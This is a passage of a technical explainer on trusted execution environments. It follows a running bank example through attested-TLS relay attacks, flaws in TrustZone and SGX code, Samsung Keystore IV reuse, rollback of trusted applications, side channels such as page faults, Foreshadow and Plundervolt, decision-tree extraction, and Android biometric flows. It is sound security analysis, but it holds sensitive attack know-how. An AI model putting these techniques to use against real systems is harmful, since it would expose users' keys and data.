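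Sardar, Moustafa and Aura (2026), in *Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing*, found that attested TLS protocols, including one from Intel, sent a quote in place of the usual certificate and did not verify the server's identity. An attacker could therefore divert the bank's connection to any machine in the world that ran the same software in a TEE. If the attacker had broken into that one machine, perhaps with an interposer, the bank would accept its quote and send it customers' payments.

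The bank's key release has the same weakness, because the bank checked the enclave's code but not which server it was on. The bank can fix this by accepting quotes only from processors on a list from its provider, now that each processor has its own certificate. IETF's *SEAT Use Cases* (2026), a draft from the internet standards body, similarly recommends that attestation should add to ordinary server authentication instead of replacing it, and that the evidence should be tied to an identifier for the machine.

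In a relay attack, the quote comes from the genuine machine, but the connection ends at the attacker's. The attacker obtains the private key that the genuine TEE uses for its connections. When the bank connects, the attacker forwards the bank's nonce to the genuine machine, gets a new quote, and passes it back. The attacker then completes the TLS connection with the stolen key and can decrypt the payment data the bank sends.

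*Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful* (Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues, 2026) used a protocol analysis program to test seven ways of tying a quote to a TLS connection during the connection's setup. None prevented relay attacks. The flaw received a severity score of 7.5 out of 10 in March 2026. In July, the Confidential Computing Consortium archived its own vulnerable implementation, and a proposed internet standard was withdrawn by its authors. SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) named two affected products, Meta's Private Processing for WhatsApp and Contrast, from the German company Edgeless Systems. According to Sardar, the security firm Trail of Bits had missed the problem in an extensive review of Meta's system. OffSeq's *Contrast before 1.16.0 is susceptible to remote attestation relay attacks* (2026),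 from late September, suggests that Contrast has since been fixed.

How much this matters depends on how an attacker would get the private key. *TEE Anchor* assumes that this would take a physical attack. If so, proof that a trusted organization runs the machine addresses both relay and diversion. Sardar and colleagues reply that bad software can be enough. Programs inside the TEE usually generate the key, and if their random numbers are predictable, a remote attacker can guess it. They point to a flaw in AMD's Zen 5 processors, which could return poor random numbers while signaling success. Nobody has shown that this flaw broke an attested connection, but it makes the assumption in *TEE Anchor* look optimistic.

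Their proposed remedy is to attest after the connection is established. By then the bank and the server share a secret unique to the connection, and the server can include a value derived from it in the quote. A quote from any other connection will not match. In March, Sardar (2026) listed no known attacks on this approach. *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (2026) also ties the evidence to the current connection and checks the server's identity separately, without changing existing applications or their certificates.

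## The trusted computing base: whose code can break the protection

Neither a valid quote nor a phone maker's signature shows that the code is free of bugs. Both designs therefore depend on the quality of everything in their trusted computing base (TCB).

### What has to be correct

| Design | Component | Who usually writes it | What a flaw can expose |
|---|---|---|---|
| TrustZone | Boot code | Chip and phone makers | Everything that starts after it |
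| TrustZone | Secure monitor | Arm or the chip maker | Both worlds |
| TrustZone | Trusted OS and its drivers | The chip maker, or a specialist such as Trustonic | Every trusted application, and usually the normal world |
| TrustZone | Trusted applications | Phone makers, chip makers and outside companies | The application's own secrets, and often much more |
| SGX | Processor and microcode | Intel | Every enclave on the machine |
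| SGX | Quoting enclave | Intel | The key that signs quotes, so an attacker can vouch for fake enclaves |
| SGX | Enclave code and its libraries | The developer and its suppliers | That enclave |

TrustZone also depends on its processor and on the filters that control access to memory and devices. An SGX enclave usually contains code that its developer did not write. According to *CCX* (2026), most SGX applications use Intel's software development kit, which adds a runtime and a small C library inside the enclave.

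A bank that runs an SGX enclave relies on Intel, its own programmers and the libraries they chose. On a phone that uses TrustZone, the bank's secrets also depend on a trusted OS that the bank did not choose, and often on other companies' trusted applications. *ReZone* (2022) points out that the trusted OS has unrestricted access to the memory of both the secure and normal worlds, so it can have more power than Android's kernel even though it is a small program.

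### The argument from size

The usual case for a TEE is that it has less trusted code and is therefore safer. Cerdeira (2024), in *Towards Trustworthy TrustZone-Assisted TEEs*, writes that the frequent discovery of critical flaws has challenged this assumption for TrustZone. The argument needs five premises:

1. The protected side has far less code than an ordinary operating system.
2. Less code has fewer serious flaws.
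3. An attacker can reach that code only through a narrow interface.
4. A single flaw does limited damage.
5. Once the maker fixes a flaw, attackers can no longer use it.

TrustZone's trusted code is smaller than the Linux kernel, though by less than people often suggest. Cerdeira and colleagues measured the firmware of several systems and found that on a Google Pixel XL, Qualcomm's monitor and trusted OS took up 1.6 megabytes and the trusted applications another 2.7. On a Samsung Galaxy S7, Trustonic's core took up only 350 kilobytes, but the trusted applications took up 5 megabytes. The Linux kernel they used for comparison was 19 megabytes. Qualcomm's monitor and trusted OS are therefore about a twelfth of its size, although Cerdeira and colleagues describe trusted kernels as about a thousand times smaller than Linux.

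There are also many trusted applications. In *Spill the TeA*, Busch, Mao and Payer found 187 different ones for the Samsung phones they studied and 106 for the Xiaomi phones.

### 124 vulnerabilities in five vendors' systems and others

To find out how often this code fails, Cerdeira and colleagues collected 207 bug reports from 2013 to mid-2018. They focused on systems from Qualcomm, Trustonic, Huawei, Nvidia and Linaro, which maintained OP-TEE. The reports came from public vulnerability databases, Samsung's own database, research papers and OP-TEE's source code. The researchers also reverse-engineered some of the firmware.

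Of the 207 reports, 124 had a CVE number. The researchers rated 53 of these critical, meaning a severity score of at least 9 out of 10. Linux had 1,647 CVEs over the period, 242 of them critical. The smaller systems had far fewer known flaws, but 43% of their CVEs were critical, compared with 15% for Linux.

That comparison depends almost entirely on one company's CVEs. Qualcomm accounted for 92 of them, including 52 of the 53 critical ones. The researchers warn against concluding that its system was the least secure, because Qualcomm and its users may have reported flaws more diligently. The same caution applies to the comparison with Linux. Without Qualcomm, 9 of the remaining 32 CVEs (28%) were critical or in the next category, severe, which is about the same as Linux's 30%.

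The study is stronger evidence about the kinds of mistakes than about their rate. Of 187 implementation bugs, 121 were failures to check inputs or outputs properly: 62 in trusted applications, 52 in trusted kernels, 5 in boot loaders and 2 in monitors. One was in Arm's reference monitor, in code meant to detect arithmetic overflows. All these figures are lower bounds, because most of the software is closed and the study covers only reported flaws.

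### Wide interfaces and missing defenses

The interface to the secure world is also fairly wide. Widevine, the film-protection application that Beniamini hijacked, accepted 70 commands, many involving complicated media data. Qualcomm's trusted OS let every trusted application use all 69 of its system calls, and its kernel did not check the memory addresses that applications passed to it.

Modern operating systems are designed to make any remaining bugs hard to exploit. One method is to load each program at a random address, so that an attacker doesn't know where its code and data are. Trustonic's system loaded every trusted application at the same address, and Qualcomm's chose from only about 512 positions. None of the five systems randomized the trusted kernel's address.

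Another defense places a secret value next to a function's return address, so that a buffer overflow changes the value and can be detected. Of the five systems, only Qualcomm's had this defense. Huawei's did not even prevent the processor from executing data as code. Beniamini (2017) had also found that Qualcomm's and Trustonic's systems lagged behind modern operating systems.

A single flaw could also do damage far outside the application that contained it. The Widevine case showed this on Qualcomm's system, where any trusted application could map the normal world's memory. Trustonic's system allowed only special driver applications to do this, but Samsung's driver on that system accepted requests from 34 other applications, and a flaw in any of them could give an attacker control of Android.

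A malicious app can sometimes corrupt Android's kernel without hijacking a trusted application. It passes the trusted application a kernel address as the place to write a result. If the trusted application checks only that the address is outside secure memory, it will overwrite the kernel. *MATEE* (2026) reports that attackers can still get around the address checks in Qualcomm's and Trustonic's systems. OP-TEE blocks the attack by requiring these addresses to refer to shared memory.

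### A number in place of an address

OP-TEE's check applies only to a parameter that the caller has labeled as an address. *GlobalConfusion*, by Busch, Mao and Payer, examines what happens when the caller uses the wrong label.

Under GlobalPlatform's standard, an app can send a trusted application up to four parameters with each command. Each parameter is either a number or a reference to a block of memory, and both kinds are stored in the same bytes. A separate field indicates the kind. The trusted application should check that this field matches the expected kind, but the standard leaves it to the programmer to write that check.

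Suppose a command expects a reference to a buffer, and the attacker instead sends the number 50,000, labeled as a number. The trusted OS passes it on unchanged because a number needs no address check. If the trusted application doesn't check the label, it treats 50,000 as an address and reads or writes there, in its own protected memory, and the attacker can choose any address by changing the number.

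The researchers built a tool to find this mistake and ran it on 14,777 trusted applications from phones of the five largest Android makers. After they removed duplicates, 131 different applications used the standard, and 33 lacked the check at least once. Nine of the flaws were already public, makers had silently fixed ten, and 14 were new and still present in the latest versions.

The researchers then took control of one of these applications on a Xiaomi phone. The phone's trusted OS randomized addresses, but the application's replies revealed which addresses were valid, so the researchers could find its stack and overwrite a return address.

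They propose making each trusted application declare the expected types when it starts, so that the trusted OS can refuse everything else. If a developer forgot a declaration, the command would fail instead of being left open to attack. They added this to OP-TEE in 427 lines of code and sent the proposal to GlobalPlatform. Developers would have to update every existing application once.

### Samsung's key storage

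A design flaw can break the protection even when the code handles memory correctly. Shakevsky, Ronen and Wool, in *Trust Dies in Darkness*, reverse-engineered the trusted application behind Android's Keystore on Samsung's Galaxy S8, S9, S10, S20 and S21. The application encrypts each key and gives the result, called a blob, to Android for storage. Malware that controls Android can copy the blob but should not be able to decrypt it.

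The application used AES-GCM, which combines the plaintext with a stream of bits determined by the encryption key and an initialization vector (IV). An IV must never repeat under the same encryption key, but on the S9 the caller could choose it. An attacker could therefore take the blob of a secret key, read its IV, and have the application encrypt a key that the attacker already knew with the same IV and the same encryption key. Ignoring the parts of each blob that are not encrypted key material, the rest is simple:

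secret key = known key ⊕ first ciphertext ⊕ second ciphertext

The stream of bits is the same in both ciphertexts and cancels out. The first SGX chips avoided this mistake in their memory encryption by giving every write a new version number.

On the S10 and later phones, Samsung prevented the attack by mixing a random value into each encryption key, but an attacker could make the application fall back to an older format without that value. Samsung removed the option to choose the IV in August 2021 and the old format in October 2021. The flaws affected about 100 million phones. Shakevsky and colleagues also used them to bypass a login that relied on a key in the secure world, similar to the one in the bank example.

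Neither a smaller trusted OS nor better memory defenses would have prevented this, because the application was working as Samsung had designed it. The researchers blame closed, proprietary design and call for open standards that outside experts can examine.

### Old trusted applications that still load

Samsung could fix the key storage with an update, but updating a trusted application does not necessarily remove the old version. Phones commonly store these applications in Android's file system, so malware that controls Android can restore an old version, which still has a genuine signature, and exploit the flaw that the update fixed.

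The defense is a version counter, like the one that protects firmware. OP-TEE, for example, can keep a list of the highest version of each application it has seen, in a part of the phone's flash storage that Android cannot restore to an earlier state. This works only if the maker raises the version number when it fixes a flaw.

Busch and colleagues found that phone makers rarely used the counters. They gathered 1,330 firmware images for 51 phone models from Samsung, Xiaomi, Oppo, Vivo and Transsion, and matched the trusted applications in them to 37 known vulnerabilities. On the latest firmware, 265 vulnerable applications would still load, and 29 of the 51 models would load at least one. Only Samsung was using the counters, and Xiaomi's phones with the BeanPod trusted OS had nowhere to record a version.

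Tests on real phones supported these results. A Galaxy S10 with January 2023 firmware loaded all seven old applications that the researchers expected it to accept, and the researchers could crash six of them. The phone refused another old application whose counter Samsung had raised. The researchers also copied a trusted application from another phone's firmware onto a Xiaomi Redmi 9A, a model Xiaomi had never shipped it with, and took control of the application.

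Raising a counter on only some phones can even help attackers. Samsung fixed a serious flaw in Widevine and raised the counter on the Galaxy A10, but not on the S10, A40 or S20, which used the same code. Anyone who compared the firmware could guess that the old version had a serious flaw, and then exploit it on the other models.

Beniamini showed the problem in 2017, and vendors have responded unevenly since. Samsung told the researchers that it protects phones released after the Galaxy S22, but that the older ones they had reported could not get the patch. On the Pixel 6 and later phones, Google ships all trusted applications inside the signed firmware and does not allow others to load at runtime. This removes the problem but also excludes third-party developers. Xiaomi, Oppo, Vivo and the chip maker MediaTek had not replied when the study appeared.

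At the end of 2025, 0ddc0de, gannimo and Philipp demonstrated an attack on a fully updated Xiaomi Redmi Note 11 in *Not To Be Trusted*. The phone's firmware contained a corrected version of a trusted application with the type-checking flaw, but the phone still accepted the old version. They exploited the old version, then used a flaw in BeanPod to run code at EL3, the monitor's level. The fix therefore gave little protection against an attacker who already controlled Android on such a phone.

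### Unsafe inputs to an enclave

With SGX, the bank avoids most of these dependencies, but its enclave must still accept inputs from a host program that may be hostile, and the enclave's runtime must sanitize them.

*A Tale of Two Worlds* (Van Bulck, Oswald and colleagues, 2019) reviewed the source code of eight such runtimes, six of them for SGX. The eight included products from Intel, Microsoft and Google. All of them had flaws, 35 in total. Some runtimes failed to check addresses properly, and others trusted the contents of the processor's registers on entry.

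One flaw in Intel's kit involved the direction flag, a single bit that determines whether certain instructions work forwards or backwards through memory. Compilers assume that it is set to forwards. The host program could set it to backwards before entering the enclave, with the following result:

1. The enclave reserves a buffer for its output, in memory that may still hold old secrets.
2. It tries to fill the buffer with zeros. The instruction runs backwards, so it erases the memory before the buffer and leaves almost all of the buffer unchanged.
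3. The enclave copies the buffer to ordinary memory, along with any secrets left in it.

The enclave itself passes the data to the host program, which never reads protected memory. Intel fixed the flaw and required a TCB recovery. TrustZone has less of this problem because Arm's simpler instruction set leaves fewer such settings to clean up.

*Ramming Enclave Gates*, by Van Bulck and Alder, later raised the count to over 40 flaws. According to *Confidential Computing on Heterogeneous CPU-GPU Systems* (2024), an automated tool called Pandora then found 200 new and 69 known vulnerable places in the code of 11 SGX runtimes.

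An address supplied by the host program can be unsafe even if it lies inside the enclave. *Relativising Integrity and Robustness* (2026) describes a sample program for encrypted connections that gave the host program the address of each session's record. When the host program later passed an address back, the enclave accepted any address inside itself. A malicious host program could send its own encryption key as ordinary input, then pass the address where the enclave had stored it. The enclave would treat that data as a session record and encrypt its next message with the host program's key.

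### False replies from the kernel

A hostile kernel can also return false results when an enclave requests file data or memory, which security researchers call an Iago attack. Suppose the bank's enclave requests up to 100 bytes of a payment record, and the kernel reports that it has delivered 5,000. If the enclave uses that number without checking it when returning a copy of the record, it will also send out 4,900 bytes of whatever was next to the record in protected memory. A kernel can also respond to a request for new memory with an address where the enclave already stores important data, causing the enclave to overwrite it.

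The enclave can detect both attacks by checking the length and the address. Other attacks are harder to detect. On the Secret Network, the blockchain that used SGX to hide transactions, the host could run a confidential transfer as a simulation that changed nothing. The enclave could not distinguish this from a real transfer, and the outcome revealed whether the sender's balance covered the secret amount.

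Library operating systems such as Gramine take over most of this checking, but they must handle a great many cases correctly. *Characterizing Trust Boundary Vulnerabilities in TEE Container Systems* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested Gramine, two similar systems called Occlum and Mystikos, and a fourth system that protects whole virtual machines and so adds an entire kernel to the TCB. One part of the testing tool made system calls from inside the protected program while another part, outside it, altered the replies. The tests found twelve new bugs.

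In Gramine, the locks that processes use to take turns were in ordinary memory, where the kernel could change them. If two processes of the fraud model shared a daily query count, the kernel could let both update it at once, so that the count missed some queries. Occlum had a different kind of bug, which let a program make a read-only file mapping writable.

The bank can avoid much of this by writing a small enclave with a single entry point that takes an encrypted payment of fixed length and returns an encrypted score, so its programmers have few inputs to check. Running the existing fraud program in Gramine avoids a rewrite, but Gramine supports 169 system calls, and the bank has to trust its handling of each one the program uses.

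## Side channels: what leaks while the isolation holds

A small enclave with one entry point and fixed-length messages gives a hostile kernel few inputs to abuse, but it can still leak secrets through side channels. A side channel lets an attacker infer secrets from the effects of a computation, such as its timing, memory accesses or power use, without reading the protected data directly.

### A fraud model on three pages

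Suppose the bank's fraud model is a decision tree, which scores a payment using a series of yes-or-no questions. The question on page A of the enclave's memory is whether the payment is over $1,000. If it is, the enclave goes to page B and checks whether the payee is new. Otherwise, it goes to page C and checks whether the customer has used this phone before.

A payment of $2,500 takes the enclave from page A to page B, and a payment of $400 takes it from page A to page C. Anyone who can observe the page numbers learns whether the payment was above or below $1,000, even though the contents of the pages stay hidden.

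An observer who knows the tree can use this to learn about customers' payments, and one who can submit payments can use it to learn the tree. If $400 leads to C and $2,500 leads to B, the threshold is between those amounts. Submitting a payment of $1,450 halves that range, and after 11 payments that each halve the remaining range, the observer knows the threshold to within about a dollar.

### What the SGX kernel can observe

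On an ordinary computer, an attacker who controls the kernel has little use for side channels because the kernel can read a program's memory directly, as *Limitations of traditional side-channel attacks* points out. Side-channel attacks have usually come from unprivileged programs that had to make noisy measurements over many runs. They mostly targeted encryption keys, which software uses repeatedly.

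Under SGX, the kernel cannot read the enclave but still controls page tables and interrupts. Hähnel, Cui and Peinado, in *High-Resolution Side Channels for Untrusted Operating Systems*, note that this control gives a hostile kernel a large advantage over an unprivileged attacker.

Xu, Cui and Peinado, in *Controlled-Channel Attacks* (2015), showed how much a kernel could learn from page faults. The kernel uses the page table to block access to the enclave's pages. When the enclave tries to use one, the processor faults and gives the kernel the page number but not the exact address. The kernel records the number, unblocks that page, blocks the previous one again and resumes the enclave. The resulting list has no noise, so one run can be enough. If two functions share a page, the attacker can often distinguish them by the two or three pages the program used just before.

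The researchers tried this on prototypes of Haven, which runs unmodified Windows programs in SGX enclaves, and InkTag, which protects programs with a hypervisor. They attacked three widely used libraries:

- A font library takes different steps to draw each letter. From the page faults, the researchers recovered the full text of *The Wonderful Wizard of Oz* without an error in each of ten runs.
- A spell checker looks up each word in a different part of its dictionary. On Haven, they recovered 88% of the book's words exactly, with a language model to resolve ambiguous cases.
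- An image library takes a shortcut when part of a picture is plain. The number of page faults showed which parts were detailed, and this was usually enough to reconstruct the picture's outlines.

The attack on the font library took 19 seconds on Haven, compared with 5 seconds for a run without the attack. These timings don't include the overhead of SGX because the researchers did not have SGX hardware. But real SGX also lets the kernel cause the page faults the attack relies on and see the page numbers.

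Encryption software also leaked secret key bits through page faults. *Preventing Your Faults from Telling Your Secrets* (Shinde, Chua and colleagues, 2015) found that an average of 27% of the bits were revealed in the routines it studied from two common libraries, and all of them in many cases.

An enclave cannot protect itself just by watching for unusual numbers of faults. The processor sets a flag in the page table when a program uses a page, and the kernel can check and clear this flag without causing a fault. *A Survey of Published Attacks on Intel SGX* (2020) describes one version of this attack that does not interrupt the enclave. *Leaky Cauldron on the Dark Land* (2017) also describes an attack that combines the processor's caches with effects in the memory chips to reach a resolution of 64 bytes, far finer than a 4-kilobyte page.

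If the bank's tree fit on a single page, every payment would produce the same page number, but an attacker could still use a tool called SGX-Step to set the processor's timer to interrupt the enclave after each instruction. *Frontal Attack* (2020) used interrupts to follow an enclave's path within a page. Intel has since added AEX-Notify, which makes single-stepping much harder by letting an enclave run its own code after an interrupt. Cybernetica's *An Overview of Vulnerabilities and Mitigations of Intel SGX and Intel TDX* (2025) includes it among the available defenses.

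### What the normal world can observe on a phone

TrustZone closes the page-fault channel but leaves the caches shared between the two worlds. Malware in the normal kernel can fill part of the cache with its own data, call a trusted application, and then time a second read of that data. A slow read means the trusted application used that part of the cache and pushed the malware's data out. If the table positions the application looks up depend on a secret key, the pattern of slow reads contains information about the key.

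Cache attacks give finer detail than page numbers, but with more noise, because other software uses the cache too. The attacker usually has to combine measurements from many runs, which is possible with a login key because malware can ask the secure world to sign many messages. In 2019, Keegan Ryan of the security company NCC Group used the caches and the processor's branch predictor to recover a complete signing key from Qualcomm's secure world on a Nexus 5X phone. Before Qualcomm released a fix, such an attack could have copied a key like the one the customer's phone uses to log in to the bank.

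SGX enclaves share caches with other programs, so the same kind of attack is possible on SGX. The kernel can also reduce the noise by keeping other programs off the core.

### Foreshadow: reading an enclave through the cache

The attacks described so far reveal patterns that a program can avoid producing. Foreshadow, published in August 2018, could read an enclave's memory regardless of what the program did.

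The attack relied on speculative execution. To save time, a processor runs instructions before it knows whether it should, and discards the results if it should not have. The changes those instructions made to the cache remain.

Enclave data is unencrypted in the cache closest to the core. In a Foreshadow attack, the kernel marks an enclave page as missing and then tries to read it. Vulnerable Intel chips pass the cached secret to the instructions that follow before raising a fault. Those instructions can load one of 256 memory locations, depending on a secret byte. The processor then discards their results, but the loaded location stays in the cache, so a later read of it is unusually fast and reveals the byte.

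Foreshadow extracted the attestation key from Intel's quoting enclave, which made it possible to sign false quotes. Intel responded with microcode that clears the L1 data cache whenever the processor leaves an enclave, and replaced the attestation keys through TCB recovery. Clearing the cache on exit does not help against an attacker's program running on the same core at the same time, so Intel also made attestation show whether hyper-threading was on. Later processors fixed the flaw in hardware.

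Other flaws of similar severity followed. Cybernetica's overview covers Downfall and ÆPIC Leak, the flaw that exposed the Secret Network's master secret.

### CLKSCREW and Plundervolt: making the processor miscalculate

A processor works correctly only at certain combinations of voltage and clock speed. If the voltage is too low or the clock too fast, some signals arrive too late and a calculation can come out wrong. Operating systems normally adjust both settings to save power, so a hostile kernel can push them outside the safe range while protected code is running.

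In 2017, researchers at Columbia University used an attack called CLKSCREW to cause errors in TrustZone's secure world from the normal world's kernel on a Nexus 6 phone. They recovered an encryption key by comparing correct and faulty results, and made the phone accept a trusted application they had signed themselves. TrustZone's memory filters could not stop the attack because the normal world never accessed secure memory.

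Plundervolt, published in December 2019, lowered the processor's voltage while an SGX enclave was running, which caused errors in the enclave's computations. The memory encryption engine of the time could not detect these errors because they occurred inside the processor, so it encrypted the wrong result and gave it a valid tag.

A single faulty signature can reveal a whole private key in RSA, a common signature method that depends on keeping the two prime factors of a large public number secret. To save time, software often calculates a signature in two halves, one for each prime, and then combines them. In a toy example, the public number is 55, or 5 × 11, and the correct signature is 17. If a fault spoils only the half for 5, the signature might come out as 39. The difference between the two signatures is 22, and the largest number that divides both 22 and 55 is 11, so the attacker has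 one secret prime and can calculate the other.

Intel's fix let a computer's firmware lock the voltage controls, and attestation shows whether they are locked. TrustZone could not get a single fix because each chip maker designs its own voltage and clock controls. Each maker has to limit them in hardware or let only the secure world change them.

Attackers can still cause faults when the processor's own controls are locked. *Confidential Computing on Heterogeneous CPU-GPU Systems* describes how Chen and Oswald took over management chips on Supermicro servers to cause faults in SGX, and found that this could permanently damage the processor. The survey also covers SGX-Bomb, which uses a weakness in memory chips to flip bits in enclave memory. The integrity check detects the change and locks the machine, so the attack causes an outage but reveals no secrets.

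### TrEEStealer: copying a decision tree

*TrEEStealer* (Sander, Rabich and colleagues, 2026) uses side channels to attack decision trees inside SGX and AMD's SEV. The attacker controls the operating system or hypervisor and can submit inputs to the model, but receives only its final answers. The side channel also reveals the path each input takes through the tree.

The attack works down from the root. It changes one feature of an input at a time, such as the payment amount or the customer's age, until the path at the chosen question changes. This shows which feature the question is about. Then it finds the threshold by repeatedly halving the range, as in the bank example. Every query also gives information about the other questions on its path, so the attack needs fewer queries later.

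The researchers tested this method on ten trees trained on public data and compared it with an earlier attack that uses only the model's answers. They measured accuracy as the share of the training data on which the copied tree gives the same answer as the original.

| Tree | Nodes | Depth | TrEEStealer: queries | TrEEStealer: accuracy | Earlier attack: queries | Earlier attack: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
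| Iris | 17 | 5 | 55 | 100% | 24 | 95% |
| Breast cancer | 39 | 7 | 305 | 100% | 597 | 81% |
| Appliances | 315 | 17 | 4,090 | 100% | 28,088 | 100% |
| Diabetes | 251 | 17 | 6,508 | 100% | 193 | 54% |
| CT slices | 469 | 32 | 20,632 | 100% | 145 | 3% |

TrEEStealer reached 100% on all ten trees, using between 55 and 20,632 queries, while the earlier attack reached 100% on only one. These figures come from running the extraction method on its own, with perfect information about the paths, so they show what an attacker could do with a reliable side channel.

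The researchers then obtained the paths from real hardware, using an Intel Xeon 6 server for SGX. Its processor keeps a history of the last 194 branches taken, to help predict the next ones, and does not clear it when an enclave exits. The researchers could read this history by running test branches and counting wrong predictions. After evaluating the tree, the machine-learning library mlpack runs other code that fills 103 of the 194 places. Each question in the tree takes up nine places, so the remaining 91 cover ten questions, plus one place that reveals the answer to an eleventh. Only four of the ten test trees are that shallow, though Sander and colleagues expect that an existing technique for reading longer histories would remove the limit.

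The attack also depends on how the developer compiled the library. On SGX, OpenCV was vulnerable in its debug build but not in the release builds tested. For mlpack, the vulnerable pattern appeared in unoptimized builds and in several optimized builds from one compiler. On an AMD server, the attack also worked on a release build of OpenCV, by interrupting a protected virtual machine after each instruction and reading the processor's performance counters.

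A dishonest administrator would need to submit thousands of chosen payments to use this attack against the bank, but the enclave accepts only payments the bank has encrypted. The administrator could work with a bank customer, but thousands of odd payments would probably attract attention. A company that sells predictions to anyone with an account is much more exposed. Limiting queries would slow the attack, but hiding the model's confidence scores, a common defense against model stealing, would not stop it.

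A basic neural network has fewer branches to observe because it mostly does the same multiplications for every input, but it can still leak where its operations vary with the input. Sander and colleagues cite work by Spielman, Oswald and colleagues on a small neural-network library in SGX. The library's exponential function used different memory pages for different values, which was enough to recover weights and biases from the network's first layer.

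### Who has to close the channels

Intel expects developers to deal with most of these leaks, and *SGAxe* quotes the company as saying that "preventing side channel attacks is a matter for the enclave developer". Intel does patch flaws that make the processor disclose protected data or miscalculate, such as Foreshadow and Plundervolt. But when a program visits different pages for different payments, there is no processor flaw to patch, because the processor is running the developer's code as designed.

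Intel has also left some speculative-execution flaws to developers. One form of Spectre makes the processor run ahead of a length check and read past the end of a list. Intel told enclave developers that software, not microcode, would have to prevent this. It updated its development kit but later warned that recompiling with the new kit would not fix every case, so developers also had to review their own code. A table in SGX.Fail lists known SGX attacks and whether Intel or the developer is responsible for addressing each one.

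This division is reasonable because the processor can't know which data are secret. Xu and colleagues considered it adequate for the small security programs that SGX was designed for, whose developers could be expected to know about side channels. It works much less well for existing software. A bank that runs its fraud program in Gramine also brings in libraries whose programmers may never have thought about a hostile kernel. Xu and colleagues point out that just identifying all the sensitive data in such a program may require an exhaustive analysis.

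### Programs that always use the same memory

The main defense is data-oblivious programming, in which a program's branches and memory accesses depend only on public facts, such as the length of the input. In the bank's tree, the enclave would visit pages A, B and C for every payment and combine the results with arithmetic:

score = c × (result from B) + (1 − c) × (result from C)

Here c is 1 if the payment is over $1,000 and 0 otherwise. The unwanted result is multiplied by zero, and the kernel observes the same three pages every time. This would also hide the pattern of addresses from someone tapping the memory bus. It would not stop Foreshadow or Plundervolt, which do not depend on that pattern.

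This protection adds work. A full tree with ten levels has 1,023 questions, and an ordinary program evaluates only ten of them for each input. Real trees are usually less full. The CT slices tree has 234 questions, and an ordinary program would evaluate up to about 32 of them for each input.

Automatic conversion can add far more overhead. Shinde and colleagues built a compiler that makes encryption routines access pages in the same pattern for every key. Without help from the developer, the compiler made some routines up to 4,000 times slower. With that help, the overhead was at most 29%, and they estimated that hardware changes could reduce it to about 7%.

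Large neural networks can be harder to protect, because some methods that speed them up also make their memory accesses depend on the input. *TENNOR* (Qu, Ateniese and colleagues, 2026) studies training for networks with hundreds of thousands of neurons in one layer. Training is much faster if each example uses only the few neurons most relevant to it, but the choice of neurons reveals information about the example.

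TENNOR hides that choice by going through the whole table of neurons in a fixed order instead of looking up the ones each example needs. It copies each group of neurons to the examples that need it, adding dummy data to make every group look the same size. The copying instructions run whether or not there is a match.

TENNOR ran in a virtual machine protected by Intel's TDX. With 325,000 neurons in the wide layer, a batch of 32 examples took about 26 minutes, compared with 208 hours for Path ORAM, a standard method of hiding memory accesses. That is a 470-fold speedup, but TENNOR used 44 threads and the Path ORAM version could use only one. With eight threads, TENNOR was 157 times faster.

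Both figures compare TENNOR with a slower way of hiding memory accesses, not with ordinary training. TENNOR is still very slow. From the time per batch, Qu and colleagues project that a single pass through the dataset's roughly 1.8 million examples would take 24,364 hours, or nearly three years. Memory use peaked at 223 gigabytes. On their smallest dataset, one pass would take about 30 hours.

TENNOR treats the positions of the nonzero values in each input as public, although the researchers calculate that hiding them would add less than 0.1% to the running time. It also does not protect against timing or power attacks. Compilers are another risk because they can turn branch-free arithmetic back into a branch to make a program faster. The researchers switched off compiler optimization to reduce that risk, but they do not claim that every instruction in the finished program is oblivious.

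The bank's decision tree is a much easier case. Sander and colleagues point to earlier projects that rewrote two standard tree-based methods for SGX so that the program takes the same steps whatever the answer to each question. Even for a tree as large as the CT slices one, a server can make all 234 comparisons in well under a millisecond, so the bank could protect its fraud model this way without noticeably delaying payments.

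## Biometric and financial data on phones and bank servers

A customer approves a payment on her phone with her fingerprint or face before the bank's fraud model scores the payment. On most Android phones, TrustZone protects the approval step. The bank keeps its payment records on servers, where SGX and similar technologies can let several banks train a model together without showing each other their data.

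### A fingerprint's path through an Android phone

The Android Open Source Project's compatibility requirements for Android 17 phones sort biometric sensors into three classes. A Class 1 sensor can unlock the phone, but other companies' apps can't use it. Those apps can use Class 2 and Class 3 sensors, and only a Class 3 match can release one of their keys from Keystore.

For Class 2 and Class 3, the phone must compare fingerprints or faces in a TEE, on a separate chip with a secure channel, or in a protected virtual machine. Class 1 has no such requirement, so malware in the kernel may be able to read the template used for face unlock.

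On a TrustZone phone with a Class 3 sensor, each step stops a different attack:

1. **Enrollment.** The customer has to confirm her PIN, pattern or password before she can add a finger. This stops someone who picks up her unlocked phone from adding their own.
2. **Capture.** The secure world controls the sensor, as it can control a keypad. Malware in the kernel can't read the image or substitute an old recording.
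3. **Matching.** A trusted application turns the image into a list of numbers and compares it with the template. The kernel can't read the list or change the answer from no to yes.
4. **Storage.** The trusted application encrypts the template and adds an authentication code before handing it to Android. Malware that copies the file gets only ciphertext, as does a thief who removes the storage chip, and the trusted application will detect any change to it.
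5. **Approval.** The trusted application signs a token, which lets Keystore use the bank's key. Malware can't forge the token.

Cameras complicate the second step because apps need them too. While the phone checks a face, the camera must run in a mode that keeps the kernel from reading or altering the frames. Android makes an exception for phones that use a single ordinary color camera, letting the kernel read the frames, for example to show a preview during enrollment, but not alter them. On such a phone, malware could record the customer's face but could not insert the recording into a later check.

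### The token that releases a key

The Android Open Source Project's *Authentication* describes what happens after a fingerprint matches. The fingerprint application creates a token that includes the time and an authentication code, which it computes with a secret key that only the phone's secure components share.

An ordinary Android service then carries the token to KeyMint, the trusted application that holds Keystore's keys. A hostile kernel can delay or discard the token, but it can't create a valid one. KeyMint checks the code and the time to determine whether the banking app may use its key. The phone generates a new shared secret at every boot, so a token that malware recorded before a restart is useless afterward.

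Android also ties keys to a random 64-bit number that it creates when the customer first sets a PIN. Changing the PIN normally requires entering the old one, and the number then stays the same. A device administrator can sometimes set a new PIN without the old one. The new PIN unlocks the phone, but the keys tied to the old number are permanently lost, so an employer who resets a work phone this way can't use the employee's bank key.

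Apps can require a new biometric match for every signature or accept one from the last few seconds. The second option is more convenient, but malware can sign its own messages with the key during those seconds.

### Apple's Secure Enclave is a separate processor

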